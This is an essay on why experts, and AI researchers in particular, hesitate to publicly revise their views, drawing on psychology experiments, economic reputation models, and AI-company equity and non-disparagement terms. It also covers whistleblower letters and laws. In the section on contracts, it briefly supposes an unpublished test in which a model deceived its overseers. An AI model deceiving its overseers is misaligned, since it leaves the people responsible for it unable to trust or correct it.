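If admitting error helps a scientist's reputation, more scientists should be doing it. The Loss-of-Confidence Project gave psychologists an easy way to do so. It began after psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", the expansive postures she had studied in a well-known paper. In response, Rohrer and colleagues invited other psychologists to publish signed statements about their own findings that they no longer trusted, and hoped that a joint publication would reward them for it.

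The project's organisers wanted the cases that were most embarrassing to disclose. They accepted only authors who had lost confidence in the main result of a paper because of a flaw in its theory or methods, and who took responsibility for the flaw. They turned away those who had changed their minds only because others could not replicate their work.

The project's website had about 4,700 page views, and public comment was overwhelmingly favourable. But by July 2018, after seven months, only six statements had arrived. Seven more came after the organisers posted a draft of their paper and reopened the call. Organisers of the project wrote two of the 13. One of them, Christopher Chabris, wrote that in a study of 16 chess masters published in 1992, he and his coauthor had tried several rules for discarding unusual data and picked an uncommon one that suited their hypothesis. Seven of the statements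 described some form of this practice, known as p-hacking, in which researchers analyse data in many ways and report the analyses that give the result they want. Others described faulty statistical models, a programming error, or conclusions that the data could not support.

In an anonymous survey of 316 scientists, about 12% (about 38 people) described a case that would have met the project's strict rules. That is about three times the number of statements the project collected. In *A self-correcting fallacy*, Rohrer recalls that almost everybody agreed the project was urgently needed, but "barely anybody" submitted a statement.

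Scientists may have had reasons other than fear for staying silent. Many of the 38 may never have heard of the project. Many of the researchers in the survey who stayed silent were unsure, and a quarter blamed the lack of a suitable venue, about as many as worried about how the news would be received. Silence can be sensible even when speaking up wouldn't hurt a person's reputation. But the project shows that people's approval of admitting errors in general is weak evidence of what they will do about their own.

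### Leaders who change a moral position

Experiments on politicians and business leaders are less encouraging. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) ran 15 studies with nearly 6,000 participants, which Fradera (2018) summarises in *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance*. In one study, nearly 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some politicians gave a moral reason ("it's a matter of justice"), and others gave a practical one, such as the cost of changing government systems. All later changed sides.

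Participants thought the politicians who had given a moral reason for their original position were more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support than those who had given a practical one, but no braver. Even people who agreed with the new position saw hypocrisy, though slightly less of it. The effect was modest and did not appear in some of the 15 studies.

The comparison includes only leaders who changed sides, so it shows how much more they lose by abandoning a moral position than a practical one, but not what either kind of leader would have lost by keeping their position. Adams, writing for the University of Utah, quotes Kreps as saying that leaders who take a moral stance "look inspiring and persuasive at first". An expert may therefore benefit from moral language at first, then lose that benefit on changing position.

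Kreps and her coauthors looked for explanations that would soften the judgement. According to the abstract that Neuroscience News reprints in *Mind Changing Can Be Risky*, leaders looked more courageous, but no less hypocritical, if they cited a personal experience that had transformed them or blamed outside circumstances.

Judgments of hypocrisy may depend more on how certain someone sounded than on whether the issue is moral. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny, Jaroth Lanzalotta and Richard Petty in which one man strongly championed chocolate ice cream, another mildly preferred it, and both served vanilla at a party. Participants found the first man more surprising and more hypocritical, although no moral principle was at stake. In another experiment, a man who had opposed the death penalty voted for it. Participants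 judged him less harshly if they knew that he had happened to hear speakers argue for it beforehand. These people acted against their stated views but did not announce new ones, so the experiments only partly resemble public revisions. Still, the results suggest that experts who sound less certain now would be judged less harshly for revising their views later.

Before an expert changes position, audiences may reward certainty. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) argues from six studies with 3,545 participants that admitting moral nuance can hurt a person's reputation more than hypocrisy does. Someone who says that lying is sometimes right may be judged more harshly than someone who condemns all lying and then lies. If so, an expert who wants admirers now has a reason not to hedge, even though hedging might make a later change of position easier.

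### Whether converts persuade

An expert may accept some loss of reputation if the revision changes other people's minds. The British environmental writer Mark Lynas had helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops, but in 2013 he told the Oxford Farming Conference that he now supported them. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) used footage of his speech to test two explanations of why converts might be persuasive. Listeners may trust someone who has given up a comfortable position, or they may find a convert's arguments stronger.

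The researchers showed 727 American adults one of three videos. In one, Lynas argued for GM crops without mentioning his past. In another, of similar length, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. In the third, he also explained why he had changed his mind. He had noticed that he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops, and had then read the research.

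Viewers rated Lynas's arguments 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale in both videos where he described changing his mind than in the one where he didn't. Because the arguments seemed stronger, viewers' attitudes towards GM crops shifted by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Changes in Lynas's credibility explained almost none of the effect, and a longer explanation of why he changed his mind didn't increase it.

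The result suggests that good arguments mattered more than the convert's personal story, but the experiment cannot fully separate the two. In the conversion videos Lynas also answered the case against GM crops, and speakers who rebut the other side tend to persuade more whether or not they once belonged to it. A fairer comparison would include a lifelong supporter of GM crops giving the same rebuttals. Also, 54% of those who saw the plain video said that Lynas had changed his mind, so many of them may have treated him as a convert too. Because the researchers asked about GM crops before asking about the arguments, some participants may have praised the arguments because they already agreed.

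Only 18.6% of viewers thought genetic modification was very or extremely important, and 8.1% said they knew a lot about it. Converts may affect people with firm views differently. In *Facing the Strain* (2023), an experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, messages from converts improved the attitudes of highly hesitant people because they found the speaker credible. People who distrust experts may listen to someone who used to share their distrust.

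### How exaggerated the fear is

The experiments on scientists mostly agree that people think better of those who admit error than of those who deny it, and that scientists expect harsher judgment than other people say they would give. Similarly, citation records show that scientists who reported their own errors had no detectable loss of citations to their earlier work. But the experiments measure ratings, which are very different from the consequences that worry scientists.

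Participants judged strangers, often without knowing their names, and had nothing to gain from damage to the scientist's reputation. In a real dispute, a rival can quote an admission for years, and a coauthor may feel betrayed by it. Ebersole and colleagues say they did not test what happens when "camps" have formed around a finding. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe research from the 1970s that may be relevant. When people gave way quickly in a brief argument, onlookers thought less of them, but the person who had persuaded them thought more of them.

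Average ratings can also hide the most harmful reactions. Suppose that after an admission, 90 of a scientist's 100 colleagues rate them half a point higher and the other ten rate them three points lower. An experiment would record a small benefit, an average rise of 0.15 points. But if one of those ten chairs a hiring committee, the scientist may be turned down for a job. Scientists may therefore have good reason to fear how a few powerful people will react, even if most colleagues would think better of them for the admission.

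None of the participants in these studies were making hiring decisions. The closest evidence comes from a separate part of Ebersole and colleagues' survey, which asked psychology researchers to compare a scientist with "boring but certain" results to one with "exciting but uncertain" results. They thought the boring scientist was better and more ethical but, by wide margins, that the exciting one was more likely to get a job, keep it and be celebrated. They were more than twice as likely to say they *should* be like the boring scientist as like the exciting one, but only slightly more likely to say they *would rather* be like the boring one. The survey measured beliefs about hiring rather than actual decisions, but if those beliefs are right, a scientist can be respected and still not get the job. Fetterman and Sassenberg also leave open whether admitting an error would hurt a junior scientist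 more than a professor.

Fetterman and Sassenberg suspect that the effects, including the benefit of admitting error, would be larger in real cases than in their scenarios. They may be right, since a real admission takes more courage than an imaginary one. But they did not study anyone whose work had actually failed to replicate, so their data can't confirm this.

### From failed findings to AI risk

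An expert who changes their mind about AI risk usually has no failed replication to respond to. That removes much of the advantage of admitting error, because the scientists who refused to admit it looked stubborn or evasive only after a replication had failed. An AI expert who keeps their doubts private looks to outsiders just like someone who never had any. The closest parallel is Dr Romberg, who volunteered his doubts and seems to have gained little by it.

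A failed replication also gives the audience a reason for the change of view. An AI expert can give one by naming the result or argument that changed their mind. The death-penalty opponent seemed less hypocritical once participants knew which speeches he had heard. Lynas's longer explanation made him neither more nor less persuasive.

How the expert stated the old view also matters. Someone who said "about 10%, and I could easily be wrong" made a practical estimate and left room to change it. Someone who called building advanced AI indefensible, or who called warnings of extinction a dishonest distraction from real harms, took a moral position. If the findings on politicians carry over, experts who abandon a moral position will seem more hypocritical than those who revise an estimate, and even their new allies may think so.

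Experts can also lose trust by revising their forecasts when the stakes are high and the public is watching. Fetterman's team warns that admitting error may help less in such cases, and cites evidence that trust in science fell when scientists updated their COVID-19 projections. The scientists were right to revise given new data, but people who wanted one firm answer could have concluded only that the experts had been wrong. Estimates of AI risk are even less certain, and anyone who follows the evidence closely may have to revise them several times.

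The biggest difference may be that changing your view on AI risk can look like changing sides. A psychologist who disowns a study of chess masters keeps the same colleagues. An AI researcher who becomes much more worried may seem to have joined their employer's critics, and a safety researcher who becomes much less worried may seem to have deserted friends who still expect a catastrophe. The other side has reasons to welcome converts, and the publicity converts receive may make up for some of what they lose. But the people who feel let down are often those who have paid the expert, written papers with them or been their friends, and none of the experiments asked such people for a rating.

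## Why a well-informed expert may keep quiet: models of reputation

An expert can have good reason to hide a change of mind even if nobody would feel let down by it. Able experts are wrong less often than mediocre ones, so a fair-minded observer who learns that an expert's first view was wrong should think a little less of that expert's ability. Economists have modelled how experts behave when they know this.

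### When silence pays

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Half the experts in a field are able and half are mediocre, and outsiders can't tell which are which. An able expert's first view is right 90% of the time, and a mediocre expert's 60%. All the experts state their first views publicly. Each later learns the truth privately from new evidence, and those who were wrong must decide whether to say so.

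If 100 experts all revise honestly, 5 of the 50 able experts and 20 of the 50 mediocre ones will announce that they were wrong. Only 5 of these 25 revisers are able, so observers should give a reviser a 0.2 probability of being able. Of the 75 experts with nothing to revise, 45 are able, so observers should give each of them a probability of 0.6.

Now take one expert who was wrong and is thinking of staying silent. Observers will assume this holdout was right, and give a rating of 0.6, unless the truth comes out. Suppose they rate an exposed holdout at 0.1, because concealment counts against the expert. If *e* is the chance of exposure, the holdout's expected rating is

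0.6(1 − *e*) + 0.1*e* = 0.6 − 0.5*e*.

This is higher than the honest reviser's 0.2 whenever the chance of exposure is below 80%. At a 50% chance, silence is worth 0.35.

Observers may realise that some experts are hiding mistakes and trust silence less, but this barely weakens the incentive to keep quiet, because most of the silent experts were right. If every expert who was wrong kept quiet and none were ever exposed, observers would have to rate everyone at 0.5. The threshold would still fall only to about 79%, provided observers would rate a lone reviser at 0.2.

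Without an extra penalty for concealment, observers would rate an expert caught hiding a mistake at 0.2, the same as one who had confessed. Experts would then do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 100%, since the worst outcome would be the rating they would get by confessing. Observers may penalize concealment because they dislike dishonesty, as the experiments on stubborn scientists suggest. Or mediocre experts may hide their mistakes more often, which would make concealment a sign of mediocrity. For ability alone to justify a rating of 0.1, mediocre experts would have to hide their mistakes 2.25 times as often as able ones.

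Harsher penalties don't help much when exposure is rare. Even if observers rated exposed holdouts at zero, an expert would do better to stay silent as long as the chance of exposure was below 67%. Treating revisers better has a larger effect. If observers rated revisers at 0.4 and exposed holdouts at 0.1, the threshold would fall to 40%.

### Claims that events settle, and claims they don't

The chance of exposure depends heavily on what the expert said. Someone who predicted in 2022 that AI would not reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was certain to be exposed within three years. Someone who once gave a 20% chance of extinction by 2100 and now privately thinks it is 1% is very unlikely ever to be exposed, and so is someone who has moved from 1% to 20%. In the illustration, either of the last two would expect a rating of almost 0.6 by staying silent.

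A delay before exposure also helps the holdout. Suppose an expert has 30 years of career left and is certain to be exposed, but only after some years. The holdout has a rating of 0.6 until exposure and 0.1 afterwards. Averaged over the 30 years, this beats a constant 0.2 if exposure is more than six years away. An expert who privately gives up on a 2040 forecast in 2026 could therefore gain by saying nothing until then.

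When the event occurs, an expert who kept quiet may also escape the penalty for concealment, because everyone sees the event at once and nobody can prove that the expert knew earlier. The model therefore implies that experts will revise checkable claims mostly after the event, when outsiders no longer need the experts' information.

Other people's failures can provide similar cover. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2012) models agents who put off abandoning bad projects to protect their reputations. When a shock forces some agents to close their projects, others with bad enough projects close theirs too, even though the shock hasn't affected them. The prospect of such a shock gives everyone another reason to wait. If AI experts behave similarly, many may revise their views at once after a well-publicised advance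 or disappointment, including some who had changed their minds long before.

The illustration assumes that every revision corrects a mistake, so it overstates the harm to experts who only update a probability on new evidence, unless observers see those updates as correcting mistakes too.

### Copying other experts

An expert may also keep quiet for fear of contradicting others. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed why managers who care about their reputations might copy each other's investment decisions and ignore what they privately know. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private hint about whether the investment will pay. Only smart managers' hints are informative, and the managers don't know whether they are smart. Employers judge them by what they chose and how it turned out.

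Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to receive the same hints, because they all see parts of the same truth. Two managers who disagree are then less likely to be smart, so the second has a reason to copy the first. If the investment fails, they can "share the blame", as the economist Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in her lecture slides, *Reputational Herding*.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) proved that managers will usually herd even without this assumption. Suppose everyone is initially 60% sure that an investment will succeed, and a manager's hint is right 70% of the time on average. The first manager gets a good hint and invests, which raises the second manager's confidence to 78%. The second then gets a bad hint, which brings it back to 60%. Success is still more likely than failure, so the second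 manager has a better chance of looking smart by investing.

The investors may lose money as a result. If success earns them $1 million and failure costs them $2 million, a project with a 60% chance of success loses $200,000 on average. A third manager also learns nothing from the second manager's decision, since the second would have invested regardless of the hint.

An AI researcher in a group that has long dismissed catastrophic risk, or long expected it, may be in the second manager's position. One private doubt rarely outweighs what respected colleagues have already said. If the doubt turns out to be right, a researcher who kept quiet gets little credit for it but shares the blame with the rest of the group.

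### Newcomers and veterans

The incentive to revise may change over a career. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, model a manager who adjusts an investment over time and wants to look like a fast learner. Able managers receive more precise information, so they have good reason to respond to it more strongly. A new manager can therefore look able by departing sharply from what everyone expected, and so overreacts to private information. Later, any large change would suggest that the manager's own earlier decisions were wrong, so the manager changes too little.

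Newcomers are free to exaggerate because they have no stake in the view they are rejecting. In the AI debate, a new arrival could make a name by announcing that the field has badly underestimated or overestimated the danger. A veteran who announced the same thing on the same evidence would have to explain why it contradicts twenty years of their own papers. If the model is right, newcomers will tend to announce larger changes of view than the evidence supports, and veterans will tend to announce smaller changes than it supports, or none.

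### When a change of mind shows talent

In Prendergast and Stole's model, admitting that an earlier choice was bad always hurts one's reputation. Li (2007), in *Changing One's Mind when the Facts Change*, found conditions under which it can help. In her model, an expert who knows whether they are able or mediocre gives a client two reports on whether a project is good or bad, the second based on better evidence. The client makes a decision, and the truth then becomes known.

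Suppose half of experts are able. An able expert's early evidence is right 80% of the time and later evidence 95% of the time, while a mediocre expert's early evidence is no better than a coin toss and later evidence is right 60% of the time. These numbers are again only an illustration. If everyone reported honestly, Li's formulas would give these probabilities that an expert is able once the truth is out:

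| First report | Second report | Probability that the expert is able |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0.72 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.39 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.17 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.05 |

An able expert whose later evidence contradicts the first report can be 83% sure that the later evidence is right. Revising gives an expected rating of 0.35 and repeating the first report gives 0.16, so the able expert revises. A mediocre expert in the same position is only 60% sure. Revising gives 0.30 and repeating gives 0.32, so the mediocre expert repeats the first report, taking the chance that it was right.

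As more mediocre experts take this gamble, a change of mind becomes a better sign of talent. With these numbers, if mediocre experts repeat themselves in more than 54% of such conflicts, a client who doesn't yet know the truth should think more highly of an expert who has changed their mind than of one who hasn't. Li shows that this can happen when clients pay far more for a star than for a good expert, as they may before a war or a financial crisis, because the chance of a star's pay makes the gamble more attractive to mediocre experts. If pay rises in proportion to perceived ability, consistency remains the better sign.

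The damage can be large even when able experts are very rare. In one of Li's examples, only one expert in a thousand is able, and a mediocre expert's later evidence is right 90% of the time. When that evidence contradicts their worthless first report, mediocre experts still repeat the report half the time, hoping to pass as able.

In Li's model, able experts revise their reports because their evidence improves faster than that of mediocre experts. If mediocre experts' evidence improves faster and a correct first report is a strong enough sign of ability, both kinds of expert repeat their first report, so the second adds no information. The result that able experts revise also depends on experts knowing their own ability. When they don't, Li finds that consistency always makes them look more able.

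It is unclear whether AI risk meets these conditions. Evidence about what AI systems can do has improved quickly, and a good researcher may well learn more from it than a poor one. But an able expert in the model revises because they expect to be rewarded for being right once the truth is known. The true chance of extinction may never be known, so the expert has much less reason to risk looking inconsistent.

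Li also compares asking an expert for one report at the end with asking for two. An expert who reports only at the end has no earlier position to defend and will give an honest best estimate, but the client never learns what the early evidence was. A single report is better when nearly all experts are mediocre, or when mediocre experts improve so fast that everyone asked for two reports would repeat their first. Two reports at different times are better when the client needs to be very sure before acting. Asking for both at the end doesn't work, because the expert can make the first match the second. A single final report may also fail if experts can volunteer early opinions, as AI experts often do in interviews and on social media.

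### Do people reward consistency?

In *Preferences for Consistency*, the economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011) tested whether people treat consistency as a sign of skill. Students at the University of Bonn had a minute to look at each of two long texts and estimate how many times the letter "e" appeared. They knew the number was the same in both. For 64 of them, another participant would see only the gap between each student's two estimates before picking one of two students for a further task with a €10 prize. Another 72 students made the same estimates, but nobody chose between them.

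The people choosing between students picked the more consistent one 75% of the time. The students expected this and kept their two estimates closer together. The estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among students whom nobody was judging.

Among the students nobody was judging, those with more consistent estimates were also more accurate. Among those competing to be picked, consistency had no clear relation to accuracy, presumably because poor estimators had made their answers match. *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), the published version of the research, also concludes that people value consistency as a sign of skill and act more consistently as a result.

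Consistency carried unusual weight in the experiment because the people choosing had no other information. An AI expert who changes position can explain why, and listeners can judge the explanation. Falk and Zimmermann accept that sticking to an old answer looks rigid when everyone knows that circumstances have changed. They suggest this is why politicians work so hard to explain what has changed since they last spoke.

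In a second experiment, 54 students estimated how many peas were in a bowl that held 3,000, and earned more for better guesses. About half wrote down a guess and showed it to the experimenter, then learned that an earlier group had guessed 2,615 on average and could revise. The rest learned the earlier group's average before writing anything. The students who guessed first ended up 512 peas further from the truth on average than the others, and earned less. Of these 28 students, 23 would have done better to replace their first guess with the earlier group's average.

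### Forecasters who revise too much

Professional forecasters do not seem to behave as the reputational models predict. In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) reasoned that forecasters who want to look good will copy the habits of accurate ones. For example, if accurate forecasters revise little, poor ones should revise less than their evidence warrants. They found instead that forecasts were biased in the directions typical of inaccurate forecasters. According to Li, the data were forecasts of US Treasury bill rates, in which experts revised too much and those who made the largest revisions made the largest errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that psychological explanations fit the pattern better than strategic ones.

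Li suggests that large revisions can go with large errors even without bias. If all forecasters are honest but few are skilled, many changes of mind will be mistaken. But this doesn't explain why forecasters in general revised too far, since they could have become more accurate just by revising less.

Later data also show forecasters overreacting. Solferino and Waldmann, in *Predicting the Signs of Forecast Errors*, examined 28,726 forecasts of the yield on 30-year US Treasury bonds. Of these, 1,100 were very far from the average of earlier forecasts, and all 1,100 turned out to be too far from it. Herding would have kept forecasts too close to the average. But Solferino and Waldmann chose their definition of "very far" after seeing the data. Also, all but 18 of the 1,100 forecasts were too high, and many may therefore reflect the same mistake.

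Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, studied a survey that publishes US inflation forecasts without the forecasters' names. When forecasters raised a prediction by one percentage point, the new prediction was about 0.2 points too high on average. They overreacted to some public information, such as the previous average forecast, and underreacted to other information, such as changes in unemployment. A model in which forecasters are overconfident in their own information could produce this mixture, but several models of strategic forecasting could not.

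These findings count against the idea that reputation explains most of what forecasters do, but they are weaker evidence about silence on AI risk. Economic forecasters must submit new numbers every month or quarter, and the outcome is usually known within about a year, so they have little chance to hide an outdated view and nobody is surprised when they revise it. Experts on AI risk usually choose when to speak, and many of their claims will not be settled for decades.

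### Strategic silence or sincere attachment

An expert who sticks to an old position may still believe it. It can be painful to hold a belief that conflicts with one's past statements, and rethinking a question takes effort. Overconfident experts may also give too little weight to other people's evidence. Bengio's difficulty in admitting error to himself would also have existed without an audience.

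Falk and Zimmermann argue that neither discomfort nor mental effort can explain their letter-counting results, because students in both groups would have felt them equally. This is a good argument for that experiment, where the groups differed only in whether someone was choosing between students. It is less convincing for the experiment with peas, where they assume that a guess in someone's head is as hard to give up as one on paper. Writing a guess down may itself make people more attached to it.

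In another of their experiments, 32 students said in a questionnaire how much of €15 they would hypothetically give to charity. When they later received the money, they gave €5.38 on average, compared with €7.63 among 32 students who had not answered the question. Most of those who had answered gave exactly the amount they had named, though nobody reminded them of it. They may have wanted to look consistent to the experimenters, or just to feel consistent.

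In the anonymous survey of psychologists, many had lost confidence in their own findings without saying so publicly, so sincere attachment to their views can't fully explain why scientists don't publicly revise them. The survey can't measure how many others should have lost confidence but never did.

A better test for AI experts would randomly assign them to answer the same questions anonymously or under their own names. Strategic holdouts would give their new view only when anonymous, whereas sincere believers would give the old one either way. The test would miss holdouts who didn't trust the promise of anonymity. Private bets could help, because strategic holdouts would want to bet on the new view and sincere believers on the old one.

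Researchers could also look at when experts revise their views. If many do so soon after retiring or leaving an employer, with no new evidence at the time, they were probably holding back. The same is probably true if experts revise more often as the date when they would be shown wrong approaches. Experts who sincerely hold their stated views should respond to evidence whenever it arrives, though perhaps too little.

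Even these tests could miss a change from one kind of silence to the other. An expert who privately doubts a position but defends it for years may come to believe it again, and would then give the same answer in a secret ballot as in an interview.

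## Employers, contracts, funders and audiences in AI

Economists who model reputation usually assume that an expert's audience only wants to know how able the expert is. But the people who judge AI experts often also employ them, fund their research or pay to read their work, and may prefer one view of AI risk to another.

### Salary and equity

Staff at private AI companies often receive much of their pay as equity, or part-ownership of the company. Equity usually vests (becomes theirs to keep) in stages, and anyone who leaves before it has all vested gives up the rest.

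Equity gives a researcher two reasons not to announce greater worry about AI risk. A public warning could lower the company's value, and it could get the researcher dismissed before all the equity vests. The risk of dismissal probably matters more. Suppose a researcher has $1 million of vested equity and $1 million still to vest. A 1% fall in the company's value would cost the researcher $20,000, but one employee can rarely move the value that much. Dismissal before the rest vested would cost $1 million, so even a 3% chance of it is an expected loss of $30,000.

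A researcher who becomes less worried usually has less to fear, since investors rarely mind hearing that a product is safe. The exception would be a researcher at a company that profits from seeming to handle something dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. If this allegation about their motives is true, an employee who called the danger overblown would undermine the company's marketing.

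### What contracts forbid

AI companies have used two kinds of contract term that limit what staff can say. A confidentiality clause forbids staff from disclosing protected information, but they can still criticize the company if they don't reveal any of it. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when it relies only on public information.

Confidentiality makes revisions in both directions harder to explain. A researcher might become more worried after an unpublished test in which a model deceived its overseers, or less worried after one in which a safeguard worked. In both cases, the researcher could announce the new view but not the evidence for it, so listeners would have to take it on trust.

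Non-disparagement clauses mostly discourage people from saying publicly that they have become more worried. A former employee who says "I used to think this company was careful, and I was wrong" is criticising the company, while one who used to think it reckless and now thinks it careful is free to say so.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used the equity of employees who left to stop them from criticising the company. The news site Vox uncovered the terms, which IT Brew (2024) summarised. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI and to keep the agreement secret. Those who refused to sign, or later broke the promise, could lose all their equity, including what had already vested.

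Employees normally think of vested equity as theirs, like last year's salary. The OpenAI exit papers that Vox published gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, and in two cases the paperwork expired after seven days. When one departing employee refused to sign and sought legal advice, the company changed its threat and told him he might be unable to sell his shares. OpenAI was not on the stock market, so its staff depended on sales the company arranged.

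Daniel Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to TIME, about $2 million in equity was at stake, and Kokotajlo guessed that it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

Vox broke the story on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that he hadn't known about the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation documents that gave the company the power to do so, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that managers had noticed it only about a month earlier.

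On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees and promised not to cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from future exit papers and released most former staff from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). It did not release people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them. The online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a quiet former employee had no complaints or was still bound by the clause.

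If OpenAI's account is right, nobody lost vested equity under these terms. But departing employees had to decide whether to sign before they knew that, and most of those who spoke to Vox had signed.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that while governments oversee AI companies so weakly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

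- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no retaliation through vested pay;
- an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets;
- no retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

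Six of the eight former employees signed with their names. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, less than two weeks after the company dropped its non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to give his name. Thirteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but the pattern is what we would expect if staff feared for their jobs as well as their equity.

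Dropping the clause also left confidentiality obligations in place. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories made few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's one concrete complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The signatories may have stopped there because their contracts prevented them from saying more or because they had little to add.

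### Coxon and Hubinger

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. He told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He said he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so he could lose money if his warning hurt that company.

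When Coxon resigned, he may have been disclosing a view he had long held privately more than changing his mind about the danger of AI. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he was still at school when he came across Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI could threaten human existence. A former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. Coxon told Axios that his breaking point was the combination of models becoming harder to monitor and growing pressure to win. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would.

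Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied to Coxon publicly and kept his job. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people behaves as intended. Nairobi Law Monthly reported that he called the risk from existing models "low".

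Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that AI could cause human extinction and that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said he was speaking in a personal capacity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter who had covered the resignation, said in a video interview with Geoff Bennett on the Twin Cities PBS website that one could have imagined Coxon's colleagues distancing themselves from him instead.

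In 2024, OpenAI employees anonymously asked for the right to raise concerns. In 2026, Anthropic employees said under their own names that their industry might kill everyone. This suggests that speaking out had become much less risky, at least for some employees at some companies.

But Hubinger was not contradicting his employer. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon was leaving when he said that neither company was acting responsibly. Employees may be able to call the technology dangerous much more safely than they can call their employer irresponsible.

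Speaking out had also become safer because more employees were doing it together. An employer can dismiss one critic more easily than a thousand, particularly if some of them are senior leaders. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, by Nolan's count, had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

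Even so, many people dismissed Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and "express fear privately". That is one man's account of private conversations, but it implies that people at AI companies still felt pressure to sound moderate.

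It would be a harder test if a safety leader at Anthropic announced that their estimate of AI risk had fallen from 10% to 0.1%. They would be disagreeing with the chief executive and, if Marks is right, with most senior colleagues, and they would be weakening the case for their own team. Hubinger's example doesn't show how colleagues would react to that.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing staff for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger to specified people. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if no law has been broken, which addresses part of the 2024 letter's complaint.

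Its protection is still narrow. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only their reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can act on them. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Someone in Hubinger's position might well qualify, but a post on X is not a report to any of those recipients.

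The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would cover employees, former employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of legal violations, security failures and a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. Federal protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urged Congress to expand the bill in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a separate Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but override state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, that draft could remove some of what SB 53 provides.

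The European Union's AI Act extends the Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the act. They can report internally or to the authorities. The directive protects disclosures to the public only in limited cases, such as when earlier reports led to no action or the danger is imminent.

None of these laws protects a change of opinion as such. An employee who discovers that a colleague faked a safety test has something to report, but one whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15% after a year of reading has only changed their judgement. If the estimate instead falls from 15% to 5%, the employee is reporting less danger than before. Even the principles in the 2024 letter cover "risk-related concerns", a phrase that does not easily describe the view that one's employer worries too much about risk.

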